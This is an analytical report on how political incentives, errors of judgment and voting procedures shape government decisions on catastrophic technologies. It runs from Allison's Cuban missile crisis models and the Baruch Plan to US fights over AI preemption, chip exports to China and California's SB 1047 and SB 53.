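# Non-rational factors in government decisions on catastrophic and emerging technological risks

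## What counts as a non-rational factor

Non-rational factors are influences on a government decision other than an estimate of what it will do for the public. A cabinet may turn down a vaccine stockpile to keep a small party in its coalition, approve a missile defence because voters like the idea, or sign a non-binding declaration on artificial intelligence (AI). Political scientists have studied such influences for more than half a century, mostly in foreign policy and in domestic policy such as taxes and welfare. These influences matter more when a technology could kill millions of people, as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses could and advanced AI perhaps could, because the government may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

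Much advice to governments on these risks assumes that a good enough analysis will lead them to act. How often it does, and what leads them to act when it does not, are empirical questions. Answering them requires a standard to compare with what governments do.

### The benchmark

In this report, policy analysis means choosing among options by estimating their effects on the public and weighting each effect by its probability. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion a year. A programme that costs $2 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster saves an expected $5 billion a year, for an expected net gain of $3 billion. The expected savings exceed the programme's cost as long as the true yearly chance of disaster without it is above 1 in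 2,500.

The same programme looks different to a minister with a four-year term.

| Period | Chance of disaster without the programme | Chance with it | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.05% | $2 billion |
| 4 years | 0.40% | 0.20% | $8 billion |
| 40 years | 3.9% | 2.0% | $80 billion |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 4.9% | $200 billion |

Over her term she spends $8 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. In 499 out of 500 such terms, the money makes no difference to whether a disaster happens. In the remaining one it prevents a disaster, but she can't show that it did, because a year in which the programme stopped a disaster looks the same as a year in which none was coming.

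Suppose also that she would certainly lose the next election if a disaster happened. The programme then improves her chance of re-election by at most 0.2 percentage points. If spending $2 billion a year on roads would improve it by one point, the roads are worth at least five times as much to her, even though the programme may be far better for the country. Impatience doesn't explain this preference, because the public pays for the protection and benefits from it in the same year. Even a government that ignored everything beyond the next twelve months ought to buy it.

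Expected value is a limited benchmark because it is only one defensible decision rule. A public that dreads ruin might reasonably pay more than the expected saving, and human extinction has no agreed monetary value. Rejecting the programme is also weak evidence of a non-rational factor. An official who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 will calculate an expected saving of $500 million and reject the programme on the basis of competent analysis. A sound decision can also have a non-analytical cause, since a minister may approve the programme because the factory is in her constituency.

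### Three senses of the word

People who call a government's decision non-rational may mean any of three quite different things.

The minister who prefers roads is rational in the ordinary sense that she knows what she wants and chooses the best way to get it. Her reasoning follows a political logic, in which a choice helps a leader keep office, support or standing but leaves the public worse off. A better briefing paper will not change her decision, since she may already agree with every number in it.

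A minister who makes an error of judgment, by contrast, wants to protect the public but gets the problem wrong, perhaps by treating a 1-in-1,000 chance as zero or by trusting the one adviser who tells her what she hopes to hear. Such mistakes often hurt the politician along with everyone else, and better information could in principle correct them.

A policy can also result from the order of voting rather than from anyone's choice, even when every decision-maker has consistent preferences and makes no mistakes. Suppose three ministers must choose licensing, public disclosure or no rule for a dangerous technology. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers disclosure, then no rule, then licensing. The third prefers no rule, then licensing, then disclosure. By two votes to one, licensing beats disclosure, disclosure beats no rule, and no rule beats licensing. If the ministers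 vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

A single decision can contain all three. Distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies: changed incentives for the self-interested minister, better advice for the mistaken one, and different procedures for the committee. They also leave different evidence for anyone who later tries to establish what happened.

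### Allison's three models

The best-known attempt to sort such explanations is based on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, analyzed the crisis in a 1969 article and in the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*, which he revised with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, after the release of White House tape recordings. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), the conference paper behind the article, opens with the complaint that specialists and newspaper readers alike explain what a country does by looking for the goal that would make it a reasonable choice, as though the country were one person. Allison offered two alternatives. The differences among the three approaches are clear when each is used to explain why the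 Soviet Union shipped its missiles in deep secrecy but left the launch sites uncovered during construction, and why Soviet troops camouflaged the sites only after American U-2 spy planes had photographed them.

The rational actor model treats the state as having one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. The analyst looks for a goal that fits the state's action. For example, the Soviet Union may have wanted its missiles in Cuba to be found, as a test of American nerve, or it may have thought speed more important than concealment. Allison describes a careful analysis of this kind, in which Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union at the RAND Corporation, checked one possible objective after another against the details. They rejected the idea of a test because the Soviets were also installing intermediate-range missiles,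 which were more expensive and more visible than a test required. The model in effect assumes that governments carry out something like policy analysis to maximise the national interest.

The organisational process model treats most of what a government does as the routine output of large organisations rather than as deliberate choice. To explain an action, the analyst asks which organisation produced it and what routines that organisation already had. Soviet forces had no experience of building nuclear missile bases abroad, and the units responsible followed their standard procedures, which did not suit Cuba. Under this model, the bases lacked camouflage because of those procedures, not because anyone decided against it.

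Under the bureaucratic politics model, a government's action results from bargaining among officials who share power and want different things. The analyst looks for the players, their interests and their means of getting their way. Allison had little material of this kind from the Soviet side, but some has since appeared. According to HistoryNet's review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, warned him that Cuba's sparse palm trees offered no good place to hide the launchers and that the Americans would find them. Mikoyan repeated the warning over several days, until Khrushchev told him, "Let's not talk about it anymore."

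Allison used chess to illustrate the contrast. An observer who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed plan. Or several players might be bargaining over every move, so that advancing a rook loses the side a knight but makes the rook the main guardian of that part of the board.

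Later evidence bears on the puzzle but does not settle it in favour of one model. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, has published in English more than 30 top-secret documents that the Russian defence ministry declassified in May 2022. Soviet troops reached Cuba unprepared for the tropical climate; fuses failed, equipment corroded and generators cut out. Moscow received requests for new equipment through the spring and summer of 1962 but did nothing until August. The historians Radchenko and Zubok drew on these files in *Blundering on the Brink* (2023) and judged the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" (quoted by the Wilson Center). Their account, as reprinted by Bunk, begins with the commander of the missile division flying over Cuba by helicopter in July 1962 and noticing that there were not enough palm trees.

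So at least two people saw the difficulty months before the American photographs, and a deliberate wish to be discovered therefore seems unlikely. The rest fits the organisational model (equipment and habits from another climate), a leader who had made up his mind and silenced a subordinate, or bad judgment. Allison's scheme is better at raising such questions than at answering them, and Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three models need substantial reformulation.

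### Why catastrophic technological risks are a hard case

Participants in the missile crisis had photographs of an actual threat, but most decisions about catastrophic technology concern a danger that has never materialised. Wiener (2016) named this kind of problem in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. In a tragedy of the commons, many people each have a reason to overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they see the stock decline and can learn to restrain one another. The tragedy of the uncommons is the neglect of rare catastrophes, where no such learning takes place. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, had worked on environmental policy in the first Bush and Clinton administrations, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of his public lecture.

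Wiener names three sources of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic". People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so when there are none, their estimate falls towards zero. For instance, most people think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall, but the reverse is true. The second is "mass numbing", in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. The third is "underdeterrence", in which the possible punishment is too small compared with the harm. A company with assets of $5 billion that imposes the 1-in-1,000 risk of the worked example can lose no more than $5 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is $5 million a year, compared with the $10 billion a year that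 it imposes on everyone else.

Wiener concludes from this that the public worries less than experts do about uncommons risks, although it tends to worry more than they do about dangers that people have experienced and remember. A politician who faithfully follows the voters will therefore do too little about uncommons risks.

Even a perfect reasoner could learn very little about rare catastrophes from the historical record. Eighty years without a disaster, roughly the length of the nuclear age, has a probability of 92% if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 10,000. Eighty uneventful years therefore barely help to distinguish a danger that justifies the $2 billion programme from one that does not. For this reason, Wiener bases the case for precaution on the inability to learn from experience and gives uncertainty less weight. Governments face uncertainty everywhere, and in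 most fields they can try something, watch the results and correct it. He also insists that precaution needs careful analysis, since a measure against one catastrophe can contribute to another. Research on dangerous viruses, for instance, may speed up a vaccine but may also start an outbreak.

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, the difficulty is greater. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts cannot even list the catastrophes to which they might assign probabilities, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones, a habit they call the Lucretius problem. They propose building the list by systematically writing and refining disaster scenarios. The lack of such a list is a problem for the expected-value benchmark as well as for governments. Where nobody can specify the events, a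 minister who declines to act on an expected-value calculation may have good reason to doubt it.

Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters, because the benefits come late and the people who benefit don't know it. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average wait for it is a thousand years, or 250 four-year terms, so a politician who funds protection will almost certainly have left office before anyone needs it. Residents of a town that gets a hospital can thank somebody for it, but people saved by a safety programme never learn that it saved them and may well resent the tax.

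Unlikely hazards look negligible partly because ministers and agencies mostly deal with them one at a time. A country facing a hundred independent hazards, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, would have about a 33% chance of at least one disaster within a four-year term. Halving each hazard's probability would reduce that to about 18%, a difference that a head of government might well notice.

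### Overreaction

The same pressures that lead governments to neglect a risk can also produce too much policy. In the worked example, suppose a near-disaster frightens the country, and voters pay more attention to the danger although it has not changed. A government that refused the $2 billion programme last year may now spend $20 billion a year on measures that have the same effect. The expected saving is still $5 billion a year, so the public loses $15 billion a year.

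In *Disproportionate policy response*, the political scientist Moshe Maor defines a disproportionate policy response as a lack of fit between a policy's costs and its benefits, or between its ends and its means. It can be an overreaction or an underreaction. Maor writes in *Disproportionate Policy Response by Design* that interest in the idea grew after the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the federal response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. An older explanation treats both forms as unintended results of limited attention. Governments can follow only a few matters at once, so they ignore small signals and then respond to the accumulated problem all at once. The International Public Policy Association (IPPA) inferred in a conference panel description that if policy works this way, overreaction should be normal.

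Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians often overreact or underreact on purpose, chiefly when they are vulnerable to voters. They overreact in fields where they can claim credit, either to pander to public opinion or to signal how strongly they feel. They underreact to escape blame, and an underreaction may later drive them into a deliberate overreaction. Such policies sometimes work. In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, an outsized commitment by a central bank could calm a panic that a measured one might have prolonged, so on this view the excess was intentional.

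This last possibility makes the concept hard to pin down, because a response that achieves its aim may not be excessive. Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, accepts that overreaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, since the costs and benefits may be real, perceived or both. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, object that the approach still pays too little attention to politics. A measure that is badly out of scale with the problem can still suit a government's political troubles. Calling a response to catastrophic technology disproportionate also requires knowing roughly how large the danger is, which is often in dispute.

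### What would show a political motive

Private records such as diaries, minutes and recordings come closest, because they can reveal what officials discussed when they did not expect an audience. In 1971 Allison, a well-informed scholar who reasoned carefully, made two guesses about the missile crisis from the public evidence, and private records later confirmed only one. He guessed that President Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, and the tapes proved him right. He also guessed that Khrushchev had relied on a crisis committee like Kennedy's, and even named its members, but Soviet records showed that those men were not there and that Khrushchev had worked largely alone. Private records have gaps too, because officials write some of them with historians in mind, governments choose which to release, and a motive that everyone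 in the room shares may never come up.

Timing is easier to observe but harder to interpret. If a government acts shortly before an election and the evidence about the danger has not changed, politics is a plausible cause. Often, though, new evidence emerges as an election approaches. Republicans had made Cuba an issue for the congressional elections of November 1962, which gave Kennedy a political reason to look strong. The missiles were discovered about three weeks before the vote, which gave him a reason to act regardless of the election. Timing alone cannot show which reason led him to act.

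A natural experiment, in which a rule or accident changes a politician's incentives but not the danger, can sometimes show whether those incentives affected a decision. For example, where the law allows some governors to run again and bars others, researchers can compare how the two groups treat similar hazards. If governors who can run again spend less on prevention and more on relief, ambition is a likely cause, though governors in their last term also have more experience, and a good study must account for that. Catastrophes are too rare to provide many such comparisons, so the evidence comes largely from recurring matters such as floods and budgets.

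Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence of causation. Researchers randomly assign officials to different versions of the same briefing, one of which mentions, for example, the position of the official's own party, and compare their answers. Serving politicians have taken part in broadly similar experiments. But officials don't have to act on their answers to a questionnaire, so those answers are limited evidence of how they would make a decision about nuclear weapons.

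Without evidence of these kinds, it is too easy to attribute decisions to political motives. Allison warned that an imaginative analyst can construct a rational goal for anything a government does, and a cynical analyst can construct a political motive just as easily. Maor's two motives can account for any decision a critic dislikes, because the critic can say that a leader who acted strongly was pandering and that one who held back was avoiding blame. One safeguard is to state in advance what would count against the political explanation, and to ask whether officials who cared only about the public might have made the same choice given what they knew. Another is to apply the same test to decisions one admires. Kennedy's secret bargain over the Turkish missiles helped end the Cuban missile crisis peacefully, but it also spared him from looking weak just before an election. Anyone who infers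 motives from political convenience would have to infer a political motive in that case too.

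## Keeping a coalition together

A leader who loses enough supporters loses office, so a measure that would protect the public can fail because one group of supporters dislikes it. How much this constrains a leader depends partly on how many supporters she needs.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be a dozen officers in a junta or tens of millions of voters in a large democracy. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and jobs that go only to them, or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone.

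Suppose a leader can either split a budget of 100 among the members of a coalition or spend it on clean water worth 1 to every resident. Members of a coalition of 10 would get 10 each and prefer the money, while members of a coalition of 1,000 would get 0.1 each and prefer the water. The preference switches from money to water at a coalition of 100, whatever the leader's character. Even a kind dictator who depends on ten supporters risks losing office by buying the water, because a rival can offer those supporters cash.

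A large selectorate also helps a leader keep supporters loyal. If a ruling party has a million members and its leader needs only 1,000 of them, a supporter who defects to a challenger has roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. Fear of exclusion discourages defection, so the leader can pay supporters less and keep the difference.

Protection against a pandemic or a dangerous AI system is a public good, so the theory implies that democracies should provide more of it than autocracies. But in a democracy, almost any public good wins a leader more support than handing out money, so protection competes mainly with other public goods. Suppose protection is worth 2 to each resident, but voters value it at 0.2 because they have never seen the disaster. A leader with a coalition of 1,000 would rather buy protection than hand out 0.1 to each member, but she will buy the water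 first because voters value it more.

Autocrats have one advantage in that they can expect to stay in power longer. A ruler who expects to govern for 30 years faces a 3% chance that a 1-in-1,000-a-year disaster will happen during his rule, compared with 0.4% for a politician with a four-year term. But instead of protecting the whole country, he can cheaply protect ten key supporters by giving them bunkers or the first doses of a scarce vaccine. This would not work against a catastrophe that would kill his supporters too, so coalition size should matter less for extinction risks than for floods or epidemics.

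The evidence comes from ordinary disasters. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found that disaster deaths threaten leaders with large coalitions much more than leaders with small ones. This supports the idea that democracies punish leaders for visible deaths, but it doesn't show that democracies pay to prevent something that has never happened. The theory's wider statistical support is also disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the original tests failed to separate coalition size from democracy in general, and that many of the results did not hold once this was corrected. Its originators replied with new tests.

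### When a foreign government must agree too

A leader negotiating an international agreement has to bargain with a foreign counterpart and, at the same time, with the people at home who can block the deal. Robert Putnam, a political scientist at Harvard, called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988).

Two hypothetical countries are negotiating how strictly each may inspect the other's laboratories, on a scale from 0 (no inspection) to 10 (anywhere, at any time). Both leaders would gladly accept 5. But one legislature distrusts the other country and will ratify only 6 or more, while the other legislature fears espionage and will ratify only 4 or less. No treaty can pass, although someone watching only the leaders would expect one.

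Putnam called the range of agreements that a country could ratify its "win-set". A small win-set can be an advantage in negotiations. Suppose two countries are negotiating over a number, and the first country's legislature would accept 3 or more while the second's would accept 7 or less. The negotiators might well settle on 5. But if the first negotiator convinces her counterpart that her legislature would reject anything below 6, he must accept at least 6 or get no agreement. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate its troubles at home, and if both exaggerate too convincingly, they lose a treaty that both legislatures would have ratified.

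A leader can also try to win over the legislature in advance, for instance by choosing a negotiator it trusts, as President Truman did in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

Early that year a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, worked out how the world might control atomic energy. Most of the work fell to a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. The panel reasoned that inspectors could never reliably police plants run by rival nations, because a lawful plant and a bomb factory look too much alike. If the authority alone could run such plants, the discovery of any national one would itself be a warning. The authority would also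 spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead. The report relied on early warning and proposed no punishments for violators.

Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, then chose Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier with no technical background, but conservative senators trusted him, and any treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Senators had protested to Truman in December 1945 because they feared Byrnes would share atomic information with Moscow before safeguards existed. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the appointment made him feel sick. He had wanted someone the Russians would not suspect of trying to put them in the wrong.

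Baruch refused to act as a messenger for someone else's report, and because the administration needed his name, he could insist on changes. He added "condign punishment" for violators and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the veto clause was useless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. They also thought it was harmful because it gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with all atomic weapons banned and destroyed before controls were settled. Only the United States had such weapons at the time. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan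 then stalled in the Security Council.

In Putnam's terms, Baruch made ratification in Washington more likely and agreement with Moscow less likely. But Soviet aims were probably enough to sink either version of the plan, so Senate politics explains his changes well but not the plan's failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and had no legislature to satisfy. The original report would also have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and plants, which the Soviet government was most unlikely to accept even without the clause on punishment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that radical schemes for control attracted broad support in these years, but that the support was often tenuous or cynical, and that policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

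### Preemption and the Republican majority

The coalition that returned Donald Trump to the presidency has long argued over federal preemption, which would bar US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so state laws matter a great deal to developers.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, and some feared that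 the ban would put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on child safety, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

The margin overstates opposition to the ban. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three of their votes on the whole bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50. A few Republicans who cared about state laws could therefore endanger the tax cuts, which the rest wanted more than preemption. Once Blackburn had left the deal, Cruz's allies had nothing to gain from a losing vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The result shows that most senators would sacrifice little for preemption, but it doesn't show how many disliked it.

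Trump then used powers that needed no votes in Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, addresses almost every part of his coalition. Technology companies got a complaint about fifty different sets of rules, cultural conservatives got one about "ideological bias" in AI models, and those worried about China got a warning about a race with adversaries. Trump also told his advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of the federal law they were to draft, which answered one of Blackburn's objections. A careful analyst might have chosen the same exemption, since such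 laws cost the developers of frontier models relatively little.

The White House also pressed Republican states directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but never passed the senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many factors affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop Republican voters from nominating him.

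Supporters of preemption in Congress looked for Democratic partners. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would limit state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers these changes from the industry's side. By 1 December Trahan was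 considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

There is a serious case for a single national rule, because companies would have one set of requirements to follow and catastrophic risks cross state lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle those risks. The 2025 ban, however, would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one. That makes sense for someone who believes AI needs very little regulation, but the argument that the federal government should regulate instead of the states does not justify it. The industry's best-known estimate is also weak evidence for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade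 group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about faster AI adoption.

### Investors and populists

Technology investors and populists both belong to Trump's coalition but want opposite things from AI policy. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the investors as a "tech right" that expects abundance from AI and believes regulation helps established companies and China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The populists distrust large technology companies and oppose the data centres they build. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, chairs Humans First, a group that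 has organised against AI companies from within the president's movement. "All they care about is power and control and money," she said, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

Selectorate theory only partly fits this conflict. Preemption resembles a private good, since its largest benefits go to a small number of companies and their backers. The theory predicts that a leader who depends on tens of millions of voters would readily drop such a policy, but Trump kept pursuing it after the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. This may be partly because the theory focuses on how many supporters a leader needs and largely leaves out money, and campaign donors matter far more to a leader than their individual votes would suggest. Trump's use of executive orders is consistent with this explanation, because populist senators could block a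 bill but had no vote on an order.

Another answer is that Trump sees AI investment as a public good. Madhani and Rugaber (2026) write in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* that he has staked the country's economic growth on it, and growth benefits both investors and populists. The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, a critic of the tech right, argues that only the data-centre boom has delayed a recession. If Trump believes something similar, he may think siding with the investors is the best way to keep the support of both groups. His aims would then differ little from those of an official maximising national income, at least until the next election. We could not tell from his conduct alone whether he was trying to hold his coalition together or to raise national income.

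### The race with China

The argument most widely shared in this coalition, and by many Democrats, is that the United States must not lose to China. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, explains its appeal with "creative insecurity", an idea from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*, in which an outside threat leads domestic rivals to set aside their quarrels and support national technology together. Investors can then take the threat as a reason for the government to remove regulations, and defence hawks can take it as a reason to block exports. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Trump promised in July 2025 to add as much electric capacity as China and made it easier to build data centres.

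An argument can be convenient and also true. One way to test whether the race drives policy is to see what the government does when the race seems to conflict with the wishes of a favoured company. Exports of AI chips come close to such a test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire writes that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent and electricity but lags badly in chips. Since 2022, the United States had restricted chip exports to keep its lead as large as possible. On 8 December 2025, three days before the executive order about winning the race, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip that China could then buy. McGuire calculated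 that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power that China could add domestically in a year.

Trump defended the sales, saying they would "keep America's lead in AI", since the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips (The Express Tribune, 2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and that a ban gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected market in which to improve. This is a coherent theory of how to win, and it supports selling older chips while withholding the best ones. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the Council's experts, objects that China intends to become self-sufficient anyway and will learn from whatever it buys in the meantime.

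The fee fits neither theory well. Taking a quarter of the revenue does not make the sales safe if they endanger national security, and charging for them is counterproductive if they strengthen America's position. The fee looks more like a way to share the proceeds of a deal Nvidia wanted. As of 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

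Trump's cabinet also disagreed about what the race required. Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Trump had approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting chips to China, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had failed each time to carry it out. Lutnick warned that controls would start a trade war, and the others replied that China was already waging one. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but Bessent complained about the delay on television (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). A week later he said that the proper restrictions were in place (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). He may have been showing unity with his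 colleagues, but in the meantime Commerce had issued a rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, which gave him a reason to change his view.

Trump's most unusual step was to lobby Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him on 23 November. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC. He gave the same mixture of reasons for this step. Madhani and Rugaber name the fall in the stock market and the danger of falling behind Beijing among his concerns. *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when asked whether Nvidia's falling share price had mattered, he replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." Presidents seldom admit to a market motive so readily, but Trump still had an interest in how his public ranking of the two reasons sounded.

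Congress provides better evidence that some politicians mean what they say about China. In January 2026, months before Nvidia's troubles, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block chip licences, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Most of the committee's Republicans were willing to limit their own president's policy. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure from the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders did not clear the OVERWATCH Act and two other export bills for inclusion in the next defence bill until early December 2026, and that bill had yet to pass, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Republican leaders also had a tactical reason to act before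 January, when Democrats would take control and could write their own terms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

The race with China therefore affects policy, but less than its prominence suggests. Almost everyone who invokes it argues for looser rules for developers, but politicians use it to argue both for and against selling chips. Which position on chip sales became policy depended on who could influence the president and who controlled the licences.

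### Old causes, new technology

Politicians can also support action on AI because it serves goals they already had. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of American politics, proposed a halt to new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders has campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades. In a 2025 report on the jobs that AI might destroy, he recommended a 32-hour working week. He had already introduced a bill for this in March 2024, before he took much interest in AI's effect on jobs.

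Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, came to the issue as a longtime critic of large technology companies. In 2019, his first year in the Senate, he proposed to weaken their legal immunity for what users post. In 2023 he proposed to deny that immunity to companies that offer generative AI, and in 2025 he proposed to ban AI companions for children.

Attaching AI to an older cause gives it experienced advocates and voters who already care, but the older cause tends to determine the remedy. A shorter working week would not stop an AI system from helping someone make a virus, though a halt to data centres would slow the training of more capable models whatever its sponsors' reasons. In 2025, however, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of human control. Hawley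 had not called for such a programme in his earlier campaigns. He may have become interested in AI through an old grievance and then been persuaded by the evidence about a different danger.

### Newsom's veto and the bills he signed

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, which differed a good deal.

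| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Required, and developers must publish it |
| Means of shutting a model down | Required | Not required |
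| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million per violation |

Support also shifted between SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave it only qualified support but endorsed SB 53 outright in 2025. Newsom could also cite a report from an expert group he had convened after the veto, which recommended more transparency from developers.

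In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection cannot explain why he changed his mind. It might still have mattered less to him in 2025, because a poorly chosen threshold does less harm when companies must publish a plan than when they must submit to audits and face large penalties. Companies were also more supportive of SB 53, partly because it was weaker than SB 1047.

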